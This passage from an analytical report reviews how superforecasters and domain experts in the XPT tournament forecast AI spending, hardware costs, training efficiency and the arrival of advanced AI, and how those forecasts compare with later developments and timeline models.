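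The changes in the forecasts are only weak evidence for this. The experts moved the most, so it seems more likely that they deferred to the superforecasters, or were persuaded by poor arguments, than that the superforecasters deferred to each other. People can also reach similar forecasts independently by starting from the same public figures, and nearly everyone who started from the published cost of recent models would have ended up too low. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, blamed a more general failure to take exponential growth seriously. Ian Turner replied that transport experts consistently overestimate instead, and thought the problem was that experts find it hard to adopt a new paradigm.

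### The price of computing hardware

In Question 47, forecasters predicted the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS (a billion operations, or FLOP, per second) on a widely used processor. To compare the answers with Cotra's, FRI converted them into the number of operations a dollar buys, which depends on how long the buyer uses the processor. For example, if one GFLOPS cost a dollar and the processor ran for a year, that dollar would buy a billion operations per second for about 31.5 million seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

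The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 converts to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Epoch estimated that the best processors available in 2023 already provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is six times as high and outside the superforecasters' range.

One team found that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. The team noted that many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in FRI's own question description, and so were "predicting future GFLOPS prices that are worse than the already achieved results". This part of the error had little to do with forecasters' views of AI, and better background material from FRI might have prevented it.

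Some of the gap may also reflect differences in what people counted. FRI asked for the retail price at launch, but according to Cotra, large companies pay two to three times less. Chips can also do more operations per second with less precise numbers, which are often good enough for AI, but forecasters had no reason to consider this. Cotra's own estimate rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ between 2020 and 2022 for similar reasons. A newer chip gave two to three times as much computing per dollar, bulk discounts added another factor of two to three, and developers had learned to keep chips busy about half the time instead of a third. Multiplying these improvements, using the middle of each range, gives a factor of about nine.

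The superforecasters did better on the rate of change. Their medians imply that prices halve every 4.1 years from 2024 to 2050, compared with every three years under Epoch's trend for leading processors, a tenfold improvement per decade. Some teams cited the same tenfold trend. Those who expected slower progress pointed to physical limits, scarce materials, the slowdown in chip improvements since 2010 and the danger of a war over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's chip supply. Those who expected faster progress mostly thought it would come from new technologies such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. Cotra gave these technologies more weight than the teams did and expected prices to halve every 2.5 years, but considered this the least reliable forecast in the model, especially after 2040.

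### The compute of the largest run

The forecasts of spending and hardware prices imply a forecast of how much compute the largest run would use. At the end of 2024, $35 million would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If prices then halve every 4.1 years, a dollar would buy 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, and the median budget of $100 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

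This figure is rough because it multiplies two medians, and no single forecaster necessarily held both views. But developers passed the figure five years early. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites Epoch's estimate that xAI's Grok 4, the largest model known in September 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. RAND's forecasters are now considering whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027. Epoch expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If that is right, the largest run of 2030 will use more than 2,000 times as much compute as the superforecasters' medians imply.

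### Training efficiency

For question 48, FRI asked how much less compute a developer would need to match the 2012 model AlexNet at recognising ImageNet images. The starting point was a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet. The most efficient, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

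One team extended this trend, a 44-fold gain in seven years, to project a further 8.7-fold gain from 2020 to 2024 and a 222-fold gain from 2020 to 2030. The total gains would be 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030, a 26-fold improvement between those two years. The superforecasters' median was lower, with compute needs halving every 1.6 years, or a 13-fold gain over the same six years. Some forecasters thought that efficiency could not keep growing so fast, that researchers now cared more about accuracy and scale, or that image recognition would soon be good enough that nobody would bother to make it more efficient. Those who expected faster progress thought that efficiency would matter more once developers could no longer get all the compute they wanted.

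In December 2022, after the tournament, Epoch's Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed in computer vision had halved every nine months. At that rate, efficiency would rise 256-fold from 2024 to 2030. The experts expected somewhat faster progress than the superforecasters, but even their 95th percentile, a gain of about 70% a year, was well below the 150% a year that Epoch estimated.

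Epoch's measurements don't show that forecasters will miss on this question by a factor of 20, because Epoch measured progress across computer vision, while FRI asked only about matching one old model on one test. The record of progress on that test was a table that OpenAI seldom updated, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted new entries. If researchers made training much more efficient but nobody recorded a new result, even a low forecast could turn out to be too high.

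It is also unclear how well ImageNet results apply to the efficiency of training more general systems. Cotra expected slower progress on general systems, with the compute needed halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a broad and poorly defined ability. Kokotajlo argued that benchmarks can also understate progress, since they do not measure entirely new abilities. Hadshar guessed that Cotra's point mattered more, but expected the superforecasters' 1.6 years to be closer to the truth than Cotra's range. Of the forecasts compared, this was the only one on which Hadshar favoured the superforecasters, and the only one on which they had expected faster progress than Cotra.

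## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

FRI asked two questions about when AI would match people across a broad range of abilities: in what year a single system would pass four tests, and how likely Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that these were the first forecasts of AI timelines from superforecasters with incentives to be accurate. Neither question has resolved.

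### The four tests and the Bostrom question

In the XPT, "advanced AI" means one system that meets all of these criteria:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try hard to tell the machine from a person.
2. It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
3. It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. A problem of this kind might ask for a program that finds the fewest rooms needed for a list of meetings.
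4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The player often has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, so a system that learns from its score gets little feedback.

The date that counts is when the public learns that a system has passed, which may be later than when a developer first had a system that could pass.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
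| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year of first advanced AI | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The years are group medians, and the ranges run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. At most nine domain experts answered the first question, and five answered the second.

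Both groups seem to have expected Bostrom to be harder to satisfy than the four tests. If the superforecasters' probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. The domain experts' probability reaches 50% in about 2055, nine years after their date.

### Arguments for early and late dates

Forecasters who expected advanced AI soon relied mostly on recent progress. In 2022 they had just seen the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and Gato, a DeepMind model that could do many kinds of task. One team thought that if language models kept improving as quickly as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, one might pass the Turing test within a decade. Some forecasters accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that developers can reach AGI with larger models and more data, without new theoretical breakthroughs. Others deferred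 to people who had studied the question longer, such as Cotra. One rationale gave a 55% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 100% chance that he would by 2050, on the grounds that only a catastrophe unrelated to AI was likely to prevent it.

Forecasters who expected advanced AI to take a long time noted that people had been predicting imminent breakthroughs for about 75 years, and several teams mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions. Earlier methods had also produced rapid gains before reaching their limits, and one team pointed out that nobody can tell during a period of rapid progress when it will slow. Another argued that most human behaviour isn't digitised, so most problems have no training data. Some also cited driverless cars as a sign that the first 90% of a problem might take only 10% of the work.

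Some forecasters thought outside events such as recessions, new laws, sabotage of AI systems or war might cause delays, though one team noted that war could just as easily start an arms race. One forecaster gave "never" as their latest date because they saw more than a 5% chance that humanity would die out first. One team relayed the argument that we may live in a simulation whose operators would stop us from building AGI.

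Events since 2022 have weakened the argument from past over-optimism, because AI did better than both groups expected on the three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. They have also weakened the claim that AI would struggle to generalise, as the same language models now answer examination questions, write software and prove theorems. The driverless-car argument has held up better, because a system that does very well on three of the tests still has to pass the fourth.

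The teams' discussions brought superforecasters' estimates closer together but moved domain experts' estimates further apart. Hadshar reports that the spread (standard deviation) of superforecasters' median estimates fell by 38% for the date when advanced AI will arrive and by 42% for the Bostrom question. Among domain experts, it rose by 35% and 207% respectively.

One person could have caused the last of these figures. If four experts say 40% and a fifth says 50%, the standard deviation is 4 points. If the fifth expert then moves to 70% and nobody else changes their forecast, the standard deviation triples to 12 points, while the median stays at 40%. The superforecasters' convergence is more reliable because it involved about 30 people, but it doesn't show that their forecasts became more accurate.

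### Lower and less consistent answers in the postmortem survey

In the postmortem survey, FRI asked directly about AGI and transformative AI (TAI). It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. It defined TAI as any scenario in which world GDP in some year is more than 15% above its previous high. Respondents worked alone and had no incentive to be accurate.

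| Survey question | Superforecasters (78) | All experts (58–59) | Domain experts (23) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The last two rows contradict each other. They describe the same event, and the last row allows 30 more years for it, so its probabilities should be at least as high, but they are lower in all three groups. If every respondent had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the median for the later date would also have been at least as high. Some people must therefore have contradicted themselves, perhaps because one question made them think about AI and the other about economic growth, which has never come close to 15% a year worldwide.

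Another pair of answers is equally inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years are far too few to explain these differences.

The survey answers are also much lower than those in the tournament. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' tournament forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070, compared with the 13% they gave AGI in the survey. Part of the difference may be real, since Bostrom could recognise AGI well before it was cheap enough to replace human workers. Fewer than half as many superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, and they may have been the ones most interested in AI. But the wording clearly mattered a lot, so no single figure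 can represent what superforecasters believed about AGI.

### Feeding the forecasts into models of AI timelines

FRI also put the XPT forecasts of spending, hardware prices and efficiency into two existing models to work out what those forecasts would imply about when TAI will arrive.

The first part of Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. Cotra based this estimate on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and gave it as a wide range of possibilities. The second part estimates when a developer could afford that much compute. FRI kept the first part and replaced the main forecasts in the second with the XPT medians.

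Epoch's Direct Approach model works in much the same way but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with more training compute. FRI again kept the requirement unchanged and changed the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress.

| Output | Biological anchors: Cotra's inputs | Biological anchors: superforecasters' inputs | Direct Approach: Epoch's inputs | Direct Approach: superforecasters' inputs | Direct Approach: experts' inputs |
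| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2080 or 2090 | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The percentages for biological anchors are the chance that enough compute is affordable, while those for the Direct Approach are the chance of TAI itself. Cotra's median of 2050 is from 2020. In 2022, Cotra moved it to 2040.

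Two FRI posts by Hadshar give different median years for the arrival of advanced AI when Cotra's model uses the superforecasters' inputs. The post on timelines gives about 2080, and the post on the model gives about 2090. The later year fits better with the model's other results, a 35% chance by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, because a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

Most of the change in Cotra's model comes from the superforecasters expecting spending to grow and hardware prices to fall more slowly. Cotra expected budgets to double and prices to halve every 2.5 years. If both continued from 2025 to 2050, the compute that the largest budget could buy would double 20 times, a millionfold increase, or somewhat less with Cotra's cap on spending. At the superforecasters' rates it would double only nine times, an increase of about 500-fold. The superforecasters' most aggressive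 inputs gave only a 32% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and their most conservative gave 7%.

Hadshar found that growth in spending also mattered most in the Direct Approach, closely followed by algorithmic progress. This seriously weakens both exercises, because the superforecasters' spending forecasts were already too low when they made them. When Hadshar later put personal best guesses into Cotra's model, it gave about a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly above Cotra's own figure.

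A commenter on that later assessment objected that FRI had held the compute requirement fixed, even though it is the most subjective part of Cotra's model and has the largest effect on the result. The commenter changed only the requirement, to a value they found reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. They added that a more extreme requirement could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. They therefore considered the exercise practice for the real task of working out how much compute TAI needs.

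Hadshar agreed that the compute requirement matters more, but replied that the other inputs still matter to some people. Anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement and adopts the XPT forecasts has to move their median from about 2050 to about 2090. The same forecasts might make hardly any difference to someone who thinks TAI needs far less compute. Hadshar had not formed a view on the requirement and so did not treat the 53% as a personal forecast. Both exercises seem best read as showing how much a forecast of spending matters to someone who already accepts the model.

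The superforecasters probably did not accept either model. Their inputs imply a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 in Cotra's model and 53% in Epoch's, but when FRI asked them directly, they said 3.8%. The three figures use different definitions of TAI, and one of these, growth above 15%, is especially demanding.

### Which tests AI has passed

AI has almost certainly met two of the four criteria for advanced AI. Language models came close to expert level on MMLU by 2023, and they have since solved open research problems in mathematics. By the end of 2025, the best system could fix most of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which are harder than a typical interview exercise.

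Whether AI has passed the XPT's Turing test is less certain. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four academics at its San Diego campus argue that AGI has already arrived. Johnson also suggests that machines can now do what Alan Turing imagined in 1950 and pass as human in a text conversation. The XPT criterion is stricter because a judge who knows the typical weaknesses of language models has two hours to try many of them, and the system has to succeed reliably. Success in ordinary conversation is good evidence that a system could pass a short, casual test, but much weaker evidence that it could pass the XPT's.

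The Atari game may be the last test that AI has yet to pass. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, went through a similar list of tests and found only one that AI had not definitively passed, an Atari game from 1984. The article takes this to be *Montezuma's Revenge* or something like it. This evidence is thin and second-hand, and it concerns an easier list than FRI's.

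Nobody has publicly shown that one system meets all four criteria, so the question remains open. One XPT team had foreseen this possibility because it doubted that any developer would aim for exactly these four abilities. It thought the criteria might not be met until a much more capable system met them as a by-product. Another team warned that the question might never resolve if researchers lost interest in this particular game. The official date could therefore fall years after the abilities FRI wanted to ask about arrive.

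### Has Bostrom affirmed AGI?

Bostrom has come closer to saying that AGI has arrived but does not appear to have said so. Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025) reports that Bostrom said in September 2025 that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI, which implies that it had not arrived. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a working paper in which Bostrom considers the best time to develop superintelligence. That paper doesn't show whether he thinks AGI has arrived, since superintelligence means AI far beyond human level and might still not exist after AGI had arrived.

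According to NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026), published in September, Bostrom said that AI agents have attained human-like consciousness for all practical purposes. He was not saying that AGI exists, since consciousness and the full range of human abilities could each occur without the other. But someone who says this about today's agents may be close to calling them AGI, and Bostrom has four years left to do so. The superforecasters' 1% looks much too low for a question that depends on how one person uses the term, especially when some academics already apply it to existing systems.

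### Comparison with other forecasts

Both groups' dates were late even compared with Metaculus forecasts from 2022. When the XPT closed that October, the median Metaculus forecast was 2028 for its "weak AGI" question and 2040 for its "strong AGI" question. The XPT criteria are harder to meet than those of the first question and easier than those of the second, so a comparable Metaculus forecast would have fallen between those years. The experts' median was at least six years later than that, and the superforecasters' was at least 20 years later. One XPT team knew that Metaculus users expected AGI sooner but thought those users underestimated how hard it would be for one system to do several different things well.

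Other skilled forecasters were much less sceptical than the XPT's superforecasters. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Its definition required a system to pass an adversarial Turing test against a very able person with access to experts. The forecast came after ChatGPT's release, which may explain part of the gap between 31% and the superforecasters' 1%, but hardly all of it.

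The superforecasters were closer to academic opinion. Hadshar cites three surveys of AI researchers from 2017 to 2019, with median forecasts between 2060 and 2068. The researchers were forecasting when machines would outperform people at all tasks, a higher standard than FRI's four tests, so the superforecasters were probably more sceptical than the researchers too.

Some current forecasts are far earlier than the tournament's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress by a substantial amount. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding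 up research at one laboratory. In 2022, the typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance that a system would pass FRI's four tests by 2035.

But opinion is still divided. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosion in its abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two in *The Problem* (2024), and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Ord's view is compatible with the experts' median of 2046, and even with the superforecasters' 2060. MIRI's view is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' date and, to a lesser extent, with the experts'.

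### What resolves in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute expects its next group of questions to resolve in 2030. These questions include US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A fall in participation could mean that AI is replacing workers, although ageing populations would also lower it. The 2030 forecasts of training costs, hardware prices and training efficiency can also be checked then.

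The advanced AI question will resolve whenever a system passes. If none has passed by the end of 2030, that will be only weak evidence about which group was right, because neither expected one so soon. A pass before then would be much stronger evidence, because it would fall well before the superforecasters' range, which starts in 2035, but could fall within the experts', which starts in 2029.

The Bostrom question would also separate the two groups' forecasts much more if it resolved yes than if it resolved no. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%, nine times as much. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome 99% and the domain experts 91%, which is almost no difference.
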